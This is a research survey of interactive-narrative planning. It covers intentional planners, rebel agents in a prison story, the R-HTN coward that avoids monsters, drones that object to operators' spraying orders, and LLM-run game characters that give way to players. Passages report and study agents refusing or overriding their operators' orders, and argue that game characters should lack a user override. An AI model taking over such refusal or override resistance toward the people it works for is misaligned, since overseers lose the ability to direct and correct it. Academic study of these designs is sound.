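In an IPOCL story, every character achieves every goal they pursue, so a hero can defeat a villain only after the villain has got what he wanted. *Intentionality and Conflict in The Best Laid Plans Interactive Narrative Virtual Environment* (Ware and Young, 2016) describes a game whose plots depend on characters failing.

The player controls a goblin whose master, an evil wizard, has sent him to the village for a bottle of hair tonic. First the player acts out a complete plan, such as walking to the potion shop, buying the tonic and walking home. During this rehearsal the NPCs only respond to the goblin, for example by selling him things. Then the player watches the goblin carry out the plan when the NPCs can also act for themselves, and something usually goes wrong. If the goblin dies, time rewinds to just before his death and the player makes a new plan from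 there.

A planner called Glaive controls the NPCs. The author's goal is that the goblin should die, but Glaive can use only actions that the NPCs involved have reasons to take. It links each NPC's actions in a chain that Ware and Young call an intentional path. One character must take part willingly in every step, each step must make the next one possible, and the last must achieve a goal that the character has held throughout. If the goblin steals the tonic, the town guard acquires the goal that the thief be dead, and his path might be:

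1. The guard enters the potion shop, so he is in the same place as the goblin.
2. The guard kills the goblin, so the goblin is dead.

Two paths conflict when a step in one removes a condition that the other needs. The goblin intends to walk to the junction, the bridge, the crossroads and his master's tower. A bandit who wants the tonic intends to walk to the junction, kill the goblin and take the tonic from his body. The murder thwarts the goblin's journey because he must be alive to walk. Glaive records the walks to the bridge, the crossroads and the tower as steps the goblin intended but never took, which explains why he went to the junction.

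Glaive was also much faster than IPOCL, which took over 12 hours to produce the Aladdin story, mostly because of memory management. Ware and Young report that Glaive solves the same problem in 64 milliseconds.

### Whether players noticed

Ware and Young compared three versions of the game. In one, Glaive controlled the NPCs. In another, a colleague who had not otherwise helped develop the game wrote rules for their behaviour, as a commercial studio might. In the control version, NPCs only cooperated with the goblin, so his plan always succeeded. Seventy-five people played, and the results cover 64 of them, with 21 or 22 in each group.

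Players of the versions using Glaive and the handwritten rules agreed significantly more than the control group that other characters followed their own goals, reacted to the player's actions and tried to stop the player from succeeding. Their answers did not differ significantly between the two versions, but with groups this small, the study could have missed a modest difference.

Oddly, most players in all three groups agreed that the other characters had good reasons for their actions, even in the control group, where the NPCs had barely acted. Ware and Young suspect that the control group didn't know how to answer.

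The control also makes the other results harder to interpret, because NPCs who do nothing can't appear to pursue goals. Ware and Young had also considered a version for comparison in which every NPC who could attack the goblin would converge on him unprovoked. They dropped it because the game would have been so tedious that too few people might finish it. That version could have shown whether players distinguish an opponent who has a reason from one who just gets in the way.

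The guard wanted to kill criminals and to eat, but he had no money. At the start of every story during testing, he stole food from the tavern, ate it and then killed himself because he was now a criminal. Glaive accepted this because each action served one of the guard's goals. Ware and Young solved the immediate problem by keeping him out of the tavern, and suggested that a better model might rank justice above hunger. The lawful good knight needed a similar ranking.

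### Letting personality generate goals

The designer supplied the guard's two goals. In *On Automatically Motivating Story Characters*, Shirvani and Ware (2019) propose extending Glaive so that characters acquire goals by themselves. Each character has a score from 0 to 1 on each of five personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Each pair of characters has a relationship from 0 (none) to 1 (close). The author can also mark each action as chaotic (−1), neutral (0) or lawful (1), a scale that closely resembles one of the two axes of alignment in Dungeons & Dragons.

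Two formulas then produce new goals. A character may take on another character's goal with a probability of

agreeableness × extraversion × relationship

If she sees someone do something the community disapproves of, she may instead set out to frustrate one of that person's goals, with a probability of

conscientiousness × (1 − relationship) × (1 − agreeableness) × (1 − openness)

Suppose the knight has scores of 0.9 for conscientiousness, 0.5 for agreeableness, 0.6 for extraversion and 0.2 for openness. She sees a rogue taking the purse from the altar, an act the author has marked as chaotic. If the rogue is a stranger, the chance that she tries to stop him is 0.9 × 1 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.36. If he is a friend, with a relationship of 0.8, it falls to 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.8, or about 0.07. The chance that she adopts his goal of having the purse is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.24. She is more than three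 times as likely to take her friend's side as to oppose him, because the first formula leaves out what the friend wants. The formula therefore doesn't limit the effect of loyalty, and neither did simple subtraction in the shrine example.

Emotions can produce goals as well. A character feels reproach when someone else breaks a norm and shame when she breaks one herself. If events move her mood far enough from its starting point, she chooses a way to cope, which might be denying what happened, accepting it, finding another plan or blaming whoever caused the trouble. Her personality makes some of these responses more likely. A conscientious character, for example, may punish the person she blames.

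Personality also influences which plan a character picks once she has a goal. Shirvani and Ware's companion paper, *A Plan-Based Personality Model for Story Characters* (2019), gives the example of Tom, who has the flu and needs a healing potion. An agreeable Tom takes some herbs to the alchemist and buys the potion she brews. A conscientious Tom breaks into her shop, steals the recipe and makes the potion himself, because conscientious characters prefer short plans that rely on their own efforts. Shirvani and Ware left conventionality out of this model so that authors wouldn't have to label every action. As a result, conscientiousness can favor an efficient plan even when it involves burglary.

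Shirvani and Ware had not yet evaluated the motivation model in 2019. Shirvani, Ware and Baker later tested related models with human readers in *Personality and Emotion in Strong-Story Narrative Planning* (2022). Readers could recognise characters' personalities from their consistent behaviour, and they found behaviour based on both emotion and personality significantly more believable than behaviour that lacked either or both. These results support giving characters in planned stories emotions and personalities, but they are only indirect evidence for the two formulas.

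### A prisoner and a warden

In 2019, Amos-Binks, Dannenhauer and Aha, in *Computational Models of Rebel Agent Behavior for Interactive Narrative*, connected intentional planning with the rebel agent. Their example, *Prison*, has an NPC called Smith, who wants to clear his name, and a warden, whom the player controls. The planner prepares one story, and the player's choice can lead to either of two others:

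| Stage | As planned | With revenge | With justice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alliance | Smith befriends the warden, they agree to seek Smith's exoneration, and Smith embezzles money | The same | The same |
| Smith requests a trial | The warden approves it | The warden denies it | The warden denies it |
| Smith's next move | He testifies | He puts errors in the accounts of the embezzlement scheme | He reports the scheme to the US tax authority |
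| Result | Smith is exonerated | The warden can't retire rich | The tax authority investigates and convicts the warden |

Smith's software follows the belief-desire-intention model, in which an agent has beliefs about the world, desires about how the world should be, and intentions, which are the desires it has committed to achieving. Reconsidering an intention takes a lot of computation, so the agent shouldn't do it after every new observation. Amos-Binks and colleagues make Smith reconsider when the player does something that threatens his plan.

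An intention I has an agent, a goal g(I) and a subplan T(I), which is the set of actions the agent takes to reach that goal. An intention is active when the agent has begun its subplan but not finished it. An exceptional action is a player action that removes a condition a later step needs. When the warden denies the trial, he removes a condition for Smith's testimony. Smith then checks whether, given what he believes, any other subplan would clear his name. If none would, he may replace the intention with one that has a different goal, which is called an intention revision.

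**Betrayal** involves a pair of intentions ⟨I₁, I₂⟩ for which

- an action in T(I₁) has an effect that threatens T(I₂);
- the agents share a plan for g(I₂);
- the intentions belong to different agents.

I₁ is the warden's intention to retire rich, and I₂ is Smith's intention to be exonerated. The two men have agreed on the exoneration, but the warden prevents it by refusing a trial. The printed definition gives both intentions to the same agent, which must be a slip, since the explanation and the example require two agents. Amos-Binks and colleagues represent the agreement as an action that two characters can perform when they are pursuing the same goal. Its only effect is that they share a plan.

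**Revenge** is also a pair ⟨I₁, I₂⟩, for which

- an action in T(I₁) has an effect that threatens T(I₂);
- the agent of I₂ had earlier taken an exceptional action that made the agent of I₁ reconsider an intention.

Now I₁ belongs to Smith, and I₂ is the warden's plan to retire rich. Smith ruins that plan by making false entries in the accounts. He adopted this goal because the warden had earlier ruined Smith's own plan.

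**Justice** needs only one intention I, for which

- g(I) is that another agent has been served justice;
- that agent had earlier taken an exceptional action that made the agent of I reconsider an intention.

In the justice ending, Smith reports the embezzlement, and the warden is convicted and gets the punishment he deserves under the law. The conviction also stops him from retiring rich, so it does him similar damage to the revenge ending. Amos-Binks and colleagues distinguish the two because revenge subverts a value system while justice adheres to one. Smith's revenge targets a particular plan of the warden's, but he seeks justice in whatever form the value system provides.

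### What the definitions leave out

The definition of justice doesn't include the value system, only a goal with the word "justice" in its name. An author has to decide which actions achieve that goal. If she decided that cooking the books achieved it, Smith's revenge would count as justice.

The formula for revenge doesn't require a character to want to hurt the offender. Suppose Smith responds to the warden's decision by tunneling out of the prison, and the embezzlement collapses because nobody else can keep the accounts. His escape threatens the warden's plan and follows an exceptional action by the warden, so it meets both conditions, even if Smith only wanted to reach the beach. The prose description of revenge, in which Smith adopts an intention in order to foil the warden, is closer to the ordinary meaning of the word.

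The definitions also explain the victim's behavior much better than the traitor's. Smith changes his goal because he can no longer reach it. The warden could still have granted the trial, so his change of mind doesn't meet the definition of an intention revision. This isn't a problem in *Prison*, because the player controls the warden and the game doesn't need a programmed reason for his actions, but it would need one for an NPC who betrayed the player. Because only the player can take an exceptional action, one NPC can't take revenge on another for betraying him.

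The definitions also do not determine whether Smith chooses revenge or justice. A designer could borrow from Shirvani and Ware, who let characters prefer plans with a lower or higher regard for norms. Open characters prefer plans with the lowest average norm value, so if the author marked the false accounts as chaotic and the report to the tax authority as lawful, a very open Smith would lean towards the false accounts.

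### Checking that readers recognise a betrayal

Besides the definitions, Amos-Binks and colleagues propose a test based on QUEST, the model that Riedl and Young used. For each type of behaviour, they drew a small graph of how a reader should connect events, goals and their consequences. To check these connections, they wrote twelve question-and-answer pairs, six for betrayal and three each for revenge and justice.

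For example, readers should accept that the warden denied the trial because he wanted to retire rich, and reject the answer that he did it to exonerate Smith. They should accept that Smith wanted revenge because the warden had betrayed him. They should give a poor rating to "Because he wanted to be exonerated", since revenge is a new goal rather than a step towards exoneration.

Amos-Binks and colleagues hadn't yet implemented the models or run this test. It would show whether readers follow the change of goals, which they must do for the definitions to produce intelligible stories. Testing whether Smith seems more believable than a prisoner who accepts the decision would require a different comparison.

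They also classified the three behaviours using Aha and Coman's 2017 framework for rebellion. All three count as reactive, because each responds to something the other person started. The behaviours are also visible in what the rebel does and "inward-oriented", meaning that the rebel changes his own behaviour instead of trying to control someone else's. "Inward-oriented" fits the warden, who stops cooperating, better than it fits Smith, whose bookkeeping is meant to prevent the warden from getting rich.

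The example also fits the framework only loosely. The warden rebels against Smith, who then rebels against the warden, in what Amos-Binks and colleagues call a "chain of rebellion". Neither man announces his rebellion beforehand, and Smith's revenge works only if the warden doesn't notice the errors, whereas the knight at the shrine has to make her refusal plain. Amos-Binks and colleagues add that revenge may fall outside the original framework, which was meant for rebellion in support of something constructive.

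### Refusing an order and breaking an agreement

Smith and the warden agree on a goal, the warden abandons it, and Smith looks for something else to do. He never refuses an order. The 2014 rebel agent would instead compare an assigned goal with a motive of its own. Amos-Binks and colleagues mention a conflict between the two as another possible reason to reconsider an intention, but they don't include it in their definitions.

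Whether a character has refused or betrayed someone depends partly on timing. If the player proposes the theft and the knight says no, they have no shared plan, so she can't have betrayed anyone. But if she agrees to fetch a purse, discovers at the altar that it is an offering, and hands it to the priest, she has broken a plan she shared with the player. The definition doesn't depend on why she changed her mind, so under it she is as much a traitor as the warden.

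Most players would probably judge her less harshly than the warden once they knew about the offering, but they might still be annoyed because they had been relying on her. This is another reason to check an order against a character's motives as early as possible. If the knight objects before she agrees, the player can send someone else.

### Refusals that serve the plot

Riedl and Young's princess turns down the king's proposal because the author wants her in the tower, and the rejection gives the king a good reason to put her there. In this kind of planning, the author settles her answer in advance and uses the refusal to reach the outcome they want.

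A character in an IPOCL story can't openly refuse the author. If the ending requires the knight to rob the shrine, the planner can't just make her do it, because the theft wouldn't belong to a frame of commitment. But it can search for an event that would give her the goal. In the Aladdin world, a king can give an order to any living knight who is loyal to him and in the same place, and the order directly makes the knight want whatever the king asked for. The action doesn't compare the request with the knight's other values, so Aladdin would accept an order to rob a shrine as readily as an order to fetch a lamp.

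If she had no king and nobody could coerce her, the planner would have to give the theft to someone else or fail. Her lack of a reason would then, in a sense, have stopped the author, but the audience would never know, because the discarded plan never becomes a story. The planner prevents her from acting without a reason, which protects her character less than a ban on acting against her motives would.

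Riedl and Young added something closer to such a ban when they generated the Aladdin story. They gave the planner a list of suitable goals for each character and heavily penalized any others. Aladdin, for example, could want the genie to die or the king to have the lamp. The list reflected their sense of the characters and the kind of story they wanted. A designer could leave theft off the knight's list, but the penalty would only make the planner less likely to choose it.

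*The Best Laid Plans* gives characters slightly more power over the author. If Glaive can't find a properly motivated way to kill the goblin within its search limit, the game abandons the author's goal and the goblin gets home with the hair tonic. Ware and Young intended the NPCs to be able to spoil every first plan, but a determined player at a conference found one that the NPCs couldn't spoil.

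Smith has less freedom than this. The planner can't determine beforehand whether the player will deny him a trial, so he is at least responding to something that has happened. But his new goal must also lead to the ending the author specified, which in *Prison* is that Smith is content. Revenge and justice can both lead to that ending. Resenting the warden for the rest of his sentence would not, so if Smith preferred that, the planner would have to give him another goal.

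## The 2026 R-HTN experiment: a coward sent to collect gold

Muñoz-Avila returned to rebel agents in R-HTN, a program he designed with Aha and Paola Rizzo. They presented it at the 2025 conference on Advances in Cognitive Systems and posted the paper online in February 2026. One of its characters is a coward whom a simulated player sends to collect gold on a map full of monsters. The coward keeps the player's goal and looks for a way to reach it without meeting a monster, whereas the 2014 agent would have replaced the goal with one of its own.

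### Breaking an order into smaller tasks

R-HTN uses hierarchical task network (HTN) planning, which breaks a large task into smaller ones until only actions are left. The planner does this with a library of methods, each of which is a recipe for replacing one task with a list of simpler tasks. In *Advanced Real-Time Hierarchical Task Network*, Namiki, Mori and colleagues at the game company Square Enix write that the technique is widespread in the game industry and that its fundamental problem in fast-moving games is replanning.

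Suppose the player tells the knight to fetch the lantern. One method replaces this task with three others: reach the mill, pick up the lantern and return. "Reach the mill" needs a method too. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues describe two for moving around a grid:

- If the destination is at least two cells away, take one step towards it and then reach it from there.
- If the destination is in the next cell, step into it.

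The first method puts the original task back on the list after each step, so the planner keeps applying the method until the knight is next to the mill.

An ordinary HTN planner finishes the whole plan before the character acts. R-HTN carries out each action as soon as it reaches one and uses the result to plan the next step, so the character can react to a monster that has just appeared. *Task Modifiers for HTN Planning and Acting* (Yuan, Muñoz-Avila and colleagues, 2021) had already extended HTN planning so that an agent could change its tasks after unexpected events. That agent responded only to changes in the world and had no rules of its own to follow.

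### A rule that checks every step

R-HTN represents a character's motive as a standing rule, a built-in condition that the agent must not violate. The paper calls it a "directive". Each rule δ is a test that the software can apply to any state s:

δ(s) = true if s violates the rule, and false otherwise

The coward has one rule, which is true whenever he is in the same cell as a monster. Before he performs an action a, the software goes through these steps:

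1. It tests every rule on the present state, s. If it finds a violation, it calls a repair procedure, which may rewrite the list of tasks.
2. If the present state violates nothing, it predicts the state a(s) that the action should produce and tests every rule on that. A violation here also calls a repair procedure.
3. If a repair has changed the list, the software starts again with the new one.
4. If the list is unchanged, the character performs the action.

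The second step lets the coward avoid a fight before it starts. Monsters in this game never appear in a cell he already occupies, so looking one move ahead is enough to keep him away from them.

The rule depends only on the coward's situation, so he will stop at the same monster whether the player asks him to collect the gold, inspect the far wall or walk south. His mood makes no difference either, which makes him much more consistent than the eBotworks bot.

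The rule is also all-or-nothing. The 2014 design compared the intensity of a conflict with a threshold, but under this rule a rat and a dragon would count equally as monsters. Honesty would need a similar test that bans theft outright, perhaps one that is true whenever the knight is holding something that belongs to the pilgrims.

### One detour, step by step

As an example of a repair, suppose the coward is at column 6, row 5 of a grid, with rows numbered from the top. The player has sent him to some gold at (4, 9), and a monster is at (6, 6). These positions are invented, but the repair method is R-HTN's.

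The coward's list of tasks begins with a step down, followed by reaching the gold. The present state is fine, but a step down would put him in the monster's cell. The software therefore considers the other moves and picks the permitted one that leaves him closest to the gold, counting columns plus rows:

| Move | New cell | Monster there? | Distance to the gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Down | (6, 6) | Yes | 2 + 3 = 5 |
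| Left | (5, 5) | No | 1 + 4 = 5 |
| Right | (7, 5) | No | 3 + 4 = 7 |
| Up | (6, 4) | No | 2 + 5 = 7 |

It replaces the step down with a step left, and the coward continues from (5, 5). He reaches the gold in six moves, which matches the shortest route he could have taken before. A player who wasn't watching closely wouldn't notice that he had avoided anything.

If the gold were instead at (6, 9), directly below him, the three permitted moves would all leave him five cells from it, so he might go left. If his movement methods always match the gold's column before its row, he would then step right, back to where he started. The monster would block him again, and he could pace between the two cells until it moved.

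Muñoz-Avila and colleagues say that the gaps between hazards always leave an agent some route to its destination, but a repair that considers only one step may fail to find it, depending on the order in which the methods try moves. They propose looking further ahead in worlds where an agent can't retrace its steps. In such a world, a coward might walk through a gate that locks behind him and find a monster on the only road out, even though every step until then had passed the test.

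### Three characters and ten monsters

The game MONSTER takes place on a 20-by-20 grid with ten monsters and seven piles of five gold coins each. A character collects a pile by walking onto it. The simulated player picks a pile at random and sends the character there. When the character arrives or gives up, the player picks a second pile.

At each tick of the game's clock, monsters may disappear and reappear elsewhere, sometimes on top of the gold. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues varied the probability of this from 0% to 50% in steps of five percentage points. They ran 100 episodes with each of three characters at every setting, or 3,300 in all.

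The compliant character has no rule and fights whatever is in his way. The nonadaptive character abandons his order as soon as the next step would take him into a monster's cell. The adaptive character, the coward, walks around monsters and gives up only if one is on the gold he was sent to collect.

| Average result | Compliant | Nonadaptive | Coward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals reached | Slightly more than nonadaptive | Fewest | Most |
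| Gold collected | About the same as nonadaptive | About the same as compliant | Most |
| Deaths | In more than half of episodes | None | None |
| Violations of the rule | Nearly one per episode | None | None |

The two zeros for violations confirm that the program works, but they follow from its design, since it tests every step and the game never puts a monster on top of a character. The results for goals and gold are more informative, because a character who refused too often could have stayed alive and collected very little, which is roughly what the nonadaptive character did.

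Muñoz-Avila and colleagues also tested the three designs in a navigation task with five drones, where zones of bad weather replaced the monsters. Adaptive drones reached an average of 4 to 4.5 of their five destinations, compared with 2 to 3 for compliant drones and 2 to 2.5 for nonadaptive ones. Compliant drones flew into bad weather four to six times per episode, while the others never did.

The scoring left compliant drones little chance of recovering. Each drone started with 38 points and lost 1 for an ordinary move, but 20 for a move into, within or out of a zone. After entering a zone it had at most 18 points left, so its next move used up the rest unless the weather moved on. As in the monster game, obedient characters did badly partly because the scoring penalized obedience so heavily.

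### The odds in a fight

The rules of combat make obedience dangerous for the compliant character. He and the monster each begin with 10 health points, and on every roll of a fair die one of them loses a point, until one has none left. Since the two are evenly matched, he survives half the time.

If he survives with k points, he has lost 10 − k and the monster has lost 10, which takes 20 − k rolls. The monster must lose the last roll and nine of the others, so the probability is

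P(k) = C(19 − k, 9) / 2²⁰⁻ᵏ

where C(n, r) is the number of ways to choose r things from n. He wins without a scratch once in 1,024 fights, when k is 10. He is far more likely to win with a single point left, which happens 9.3% of the time. Taking the average over all the fights he survives gives

20 × C(20, 10) / 2²⁰ ≈ 3.5 points

More than half of survivors have three points or fewer. A survivor who then meets a second monster with a full 10 points has about a 6% chance of winning. A character who fights two monsters in a row therefore survives both about 3% of the time.

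This explains why the coward collected more gold than the compliant character. A detour usually adds a few steps to his route, while a fight has about an even chance of ending his run.

### When no safe route exists

Muñoz-Avila and colleagues count the coward's detour as rebellion because the user expected the shortest path. A player who asked for gold and got it may not think of this as disobedience, since the coward refused only the route. He clearly refuses the order itself only when a monster is standing on the gold.

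*The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (Hornig and Mirsky, 2026) analyses a related problem mathematically. In the game, a leader proposes actions and a follower obeys or disobeys each one. The follower can see dangers that the leader can't. The leader scores 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for coming to harm. The follower scores 1 for blocking a harmful action and −1 for blocking a harmless one. If the leader can reach the goal safely, they do so when both players use their best strategies.

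A problem arises in what Hornig and Mirsky call a "safety trap", a set of states from which no harmless action leads to the goal. The leader keeps making proposals, and the follower can keep blocking the harmful ones. This prevents harm but doesn't achieve the goal, and the follower still earns a point for every harmful proposal it blocks.

The coward would be in a similar position if the monsters never moved and the player kept sending him to the same guarded pile. The experiment avoids this because the simulated player moves on after one refusal, but a human player might think the game is broken and keep clicking on the gold.

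Waiting could help when monsters move. At the highest setting, a monster stays in one place for two ticks on average, so the coward could wait nearby and collect the gold once the monster left. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues compare their agents to a guide dog that waits until it is safe to cross the road, but in the monster game the coward abandons a guarded pile instead of waiting.

### When cowardice pays

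In this experiment, the coward's motive seldom conflicts with the player's order, because the player wants gold and a dead character can't collect any. The result therefore supports giving an agent a rule that keeps it alive, but it provides little evidence about a motive that makes the agent worse at its job.

A small change to the game would test that. Three of the seven piles could belong to the shrine, so an honest knight wouldn't touch them. Even with no monsters on the map, she could collect at most 20 coins, while a compliant knight could collect 35. R-HTN would keep her honest because it doesn't weigh gold against rules. Researchers could measure what the player lost because of her honesty, and ask whether players still wanted her in the party.

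The experiment also can't distinguish a coward from a sensible person, because even a brave character might avoid monsters that have a 50% chance of killing him. A better test would use a monster with one health point left. A character at full health would beat it unless he lost ten rolls in a row, so his chance of winning is 1,023 in 1,024. A sensible character would fight it, but the coward would still go around it, and the player could tell that he was a coward.

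Muñoz-Avila and colleagues acknowledge that a designer could build the rule about hazard zones into the planner as an ordinary safety constraint. A more rebellious case, in their view, would be a drone that can avoid crashing only by flying through a forbidden zone, so it has to choose between two things it should avoid.

R-HTN can't yet handle such choices well. When the same test finds several rules violated, the program arbitrarily picks one to respond to. The order of the tests also creates a priority that a designer might not expect, because the program doesn't check the next state if the current one already violates a rule. Suppose the knight has one rule against leaving a sick child untreated and another against breaking into other people's property. The child is already ill, so the first rule calls for a repair, which puts breaking open the medicine chest at the top of her task list.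 If the repair procedure then makes no further changes to the list, she breaks the chest open before the program tests the second rule.

The child gets the medicine only because of where the two tests come in the program. By the same logic, a coward with rules against standing next to a monster and disturbing a grave could escape a monster already beside him by trampling the grave. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues hope to give some rules priority over others and add ways of reasoning about trade-offs. *Moral Rebel Agents* (2026) also discusses decisions under conflicting obligations, including an agent's commitments to its user and its team.

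The researchers conclude that the agents' performance in the monster game is consistent with their traits. The experiment did not test whether the characters were believable. No human player judged whether the coward seemed cowardly, and the simulated player chose destinations at random without evaluating the character's behavior.

### How firmly to refuse

The player can never override R-HTN's rules, but a character could instead object and then back down when the player insists. In 2018, Boggs, Dannenhauer and colleagues studied this choice in *The Ideal Rebellion*, using simulated drones that spray invasive plants. The herbicide kills everything within one square, so a drone objects if it sees an endangered plant in range. It tells the operator why, and suggests another target if it can find one.

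The operator then accepts the objection or insists on the original order. If the operator insists, the drone either gives in or persists, and its decision is final. Weighted random draws determine both choices. Boggs and colleagues call the operator's chance of insisting "resolve" and the drone's chance of giving in "rebelliousness", so a higher rebelliousness value, confusingly, means a more obedient drone.

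The drone experiment used a 10 by 10 grid, five drones and one operator. It tested five values each for the drones' chance of giving in and the operator's resolve, with different densities and mixtures of plants, and ran every combination three times. As the drones' chance of giving in rose from 0 to 1, the share of invasive plants they removed rose by about 20 percentage points, and the share of endangered plants that survived fell by about the same amount. Changing the operator's resolve from 0 to 1 had an effect of about 60 points.

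Boggs and colleagues explain the difference by pointing out that a drone's persistence matters only if the operator insists. But the operator's insistence matters only if the drone gives in. For a single disputed order,

chance of spraying = chance that the operator insists × chance that the drone gives in

and on average the two factors should matter equally. Something else must have made the operator more influential, perhaps the way it handed out new targets after a refusal.

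The best rate of rebellion depended on how Boggs and colleagues scored the mission. With the 20-point changes above, drones that always give in score 20 points more than drones that never do if removing invasive plants counts double (2 × 20 − 20 = 20), and 20 points less if saving endangered plants counts double (20 − 2 × 20 = −20). With equal weights, the gains and losses cancel out, and in the study the drones' firmness made no difference to the score.

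A game has no agreed score of this kind. A player who wants the treasure and one who wants interesting companions would rate the same refusal very differently, and the second might be disappointed if the knight gave in.

The drones also remember their decisions. Once a drone has persisted in refusing a goal, it automatically refuses that goal in future, and once it has given in, it stops objecting. This matters when a player can repeat an order. Suppose the knight had a 25% chance of giving in and rolled the dice again each time the player asked. After ten requests, the chance that she was still refusing would be 0.75¹⁰, or about 6%. If she rolled only once and remembered the result, the chance would stay at 75%.

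### Explaining a refusal

When the coward steps around a monster, the player may not notice or may not understand why. In *Explaining Rebel Behavior in Goal Reasoning Agents* (2018), Dannenhauer, Floyd and colleagues argued that any agent able to rebel should also be able to explain itself. One of their examples is a delivery drone that considers flying over water dangerous. Its operator doesn't know this and expects a direct route, so the drone disobeys the operator's wishes without realising it. When the operator asks why it didn't fly over the water, the drone answers that doing so is too dangerous.

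R-HTN already has some of the information for such answers. The coward stepped left because he was trying to reach the gold, and he avoided stepping down because of the rule about monsters. A designer could turn the second reason into dialogue, such as "I'm not going past that thing."

An outright refusal is harder to explain, because the agent should show that it could find no permitted way of achieving the goal. Dannenhauer and colleagues note that proving no such plan exists is generally infeasible. They suggest that the human and the agent review alternatives together, with the human questioning the agent's plan and proposing others. They describe these as open problems and haven't implemented or tested any of this.

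The suggestion would suit the knight. When she refuses to steal the purse, the player could ask whether they might borrow the money, sell a saddle or beg the priest for bread. She could accept some ideas and object to others, so the player would learn which acts she considers dishonest. But she would sound like a planner again if she recited every plan her software had rejected.

A drone's operator needs the real reason in an explanation, but a believable character in Bates's sense may lie. A coward can believably admit that he is frightened or insist that he was scouting for a better road. If he lies, he needs to show his fear in some other way, such as by glancing at the monster, or the player may believe him.

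Dannenhauer and colleagues also warn that an operator who knows a drone can rebel may suspect rebellion whenever it does something unexpected. A player might likewise mistake a fault in the movement software for cowardice. If a badly ordered method makes the coward pace back and forth beside a monster, the player may even admire the pacing as good characterization.

### Overriding a refusal

Muñoz-Avila and colleagues end with three requirements for disobedient agents, which they credit to Mirsky's 2025 work. An agent should be transparent, explaining why it is disobeying. It should be justifiable, with clear reasons based on defensible principles. And it should be controllable, so that the user can override its refusal.

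The second requirement would be a mistake for a story character. Cowardice, greed, spite and irrational fear are hardly defensible principles, but any of them can make a refusal believable if the player understands the character's reason, even without approving of it.

Giving the user control would do more damage. If the player can press a button marked "steal it anyway", the knight's refusal becomes a request for confirmation. She could penalize the player by leaving the party afterwards, but she would still have taken the purse, and the player would know they could override her honesty.

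Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, says that human designers should keep ultimate control over an AI's actions. A game can follow that advice without giving the player an override. The studio would decide how honest the knight is and what could change her mind, and the player would have to work within those limits.

Mirsky also recommends beginning with agents whose objectives fully match those of their human teammates, such as guide robots. The knight's objectives match the player's only in part, since they agree about supper but not about stealing. The knight can help by working out the purpose of the order, which is part of Mirsky and Stone's five-step model of disobedience. In that model, the agent infers the person's plan, checks whether it conflicts with the person's aims or the agent's own standing goals, and then mediates, for example by proposing an alternative.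 A knight who had worked out that the player wanted the purse to get supper could offer to chop wood instead, without being told to.

A player can also persuade a character to obey by changing its situation. Boggs and colleagues recount an example in which Briggs and Scheutz's robot refuses to walk off a ledge until a human promises to catch it. The robot then obeys, though its concern for safety has not changed. The player could likewise win over the coward by driving off the monster, or the knight by asking the priest for permission to take the purse.

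## Characters run by language models: keeping motives when the player pushes

A player cannot persuade R-HTN's coward to pass a monster, because the program checks his rule without using the conversation. A character run by a large language model can respond to whatever the player types, including an argument for doing what she has just refused to do. The model is a program trained on a large amount of text to predict what comes next, and it writes the knight's next line from a description of her and the conversation so far.

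In *Generative Agents* (2023), Park and colleagues used a language model to run 25 characters in a small simulated town. Each character started with a paragraph about who they were. The software kept a written record of what each character saw, heard and did, and looked up entries in it to decide what the character should do next. One character, Isabella, was planning a Valentine's Day party. Other characters suggested a Shakespeare reading and a professional networking event, which had little to do with her interests, but she rarely said no. When Park and colleagues later asked her whether she liked English literature, she said she was very interested in it.

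Park and colleagues suspected that instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow people's requests, tends to make both the model and its characters polite and cooperative.

Isabella gave in to other people's requests, and her interests changed to match them. A motive is supposed to exist apart from any order, but each suggestion she accepted became part of the record the software used to work out what she was like.

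### The profile and the player in one prompt

*LLM-based NPCs in Video Games* (Mian, Bradbury and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 42 papers on characters run by language models. In 37 of them, the character got its personality from written instructions. In the most common design, used in 24 papers, the software sends the model a single prompt for each reply, a text that combines the character's profile, the recent conversation, the state of the world and any rules. Only 31% of the papers gave characters a long-term memory.

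Suppose the prompt describes the knight as lawful good and generous to beggars, and the purse on the altar as holding pilgrims' offerings. Below this, the player has typed, "Take the purse. The priest told me we could have it." The model writes her answer from all of this text at once. It may well have her refuse, since honest knights in stories usually do, but no separate step compares the order with her honesty. The player's phrasing therefore helps determine her answer, whereas in the worked example of the 2014 design the conflict came to 8.2 however the player phrased the order.

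A language model may also accept the player's claim that the priest gave permission, whereas a planner would take that fact from the game. The developer can make this less likely by putting the character's profile and the facts in a part of the prompt that the model has been trained to prioritize, but the model may still accept the claim because nothing checks it against the game.

### A suspect who responds to keywords

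Some designers add a symbolic state, a set of labelled values stored alongside the prose. In *Symbolically Scaffolded Play*, Figueiredo and Elumeze (2025) did this in *The Interview*, a detective game in which players speak aloud to the characters. The player questions two suspects, Sarah and Mark. Sarah is the killer and has manipulated Mark, her lover, into a false confession. A senior detective called the Interviewer guides the player through the case. OpenAI's GPT-4o runs all three characters.

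In the detailed version of the game, Mark starts out anxious, with low cooperativeness. Certain phrases change these values:

| The player says | Change in Mark |
|---|---|
| "you're lying" | Becomes defensive |
| "you were manipulated" | Becomes remorseful |
| "you're not alone" | Cooperativeness rises to medium |
| "we believe you" | Cooperativeness rises to high |

A designer can use this table to predict roughly how Mark will react, which is hard to do with a paragraph of description. But the player can change Mark's state just by saying the right words, such as "We believe you", even if they haven't given him any reason to trust them. This is plausible enough for a frightened man who wants someone to believe him, but a knight who became willing to steal on hearing "the priest won't mind" would seem much less honest.

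Ten people played both the detailed version and one that gave each character only a short description. Each session lasted about half an hour and ended with a 28-item questionnaire. Figueiredo and Elumeze found no reliable difference on any item. The overall averages were 4.28 out of 5 for the detailed version and 4.07 for the other. Players called the detailed version "steady" but occasionally "on-rails", and the other "livelier" but sometimes confusing.

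With only ten players, the study could easily have missed a modest difference. The questionnaire also covered the game as a whole, including delays and speech recognition. The players pressed Mark for answers, but Figueiredo and Elumeze didn't measure how long he stuck to his story.

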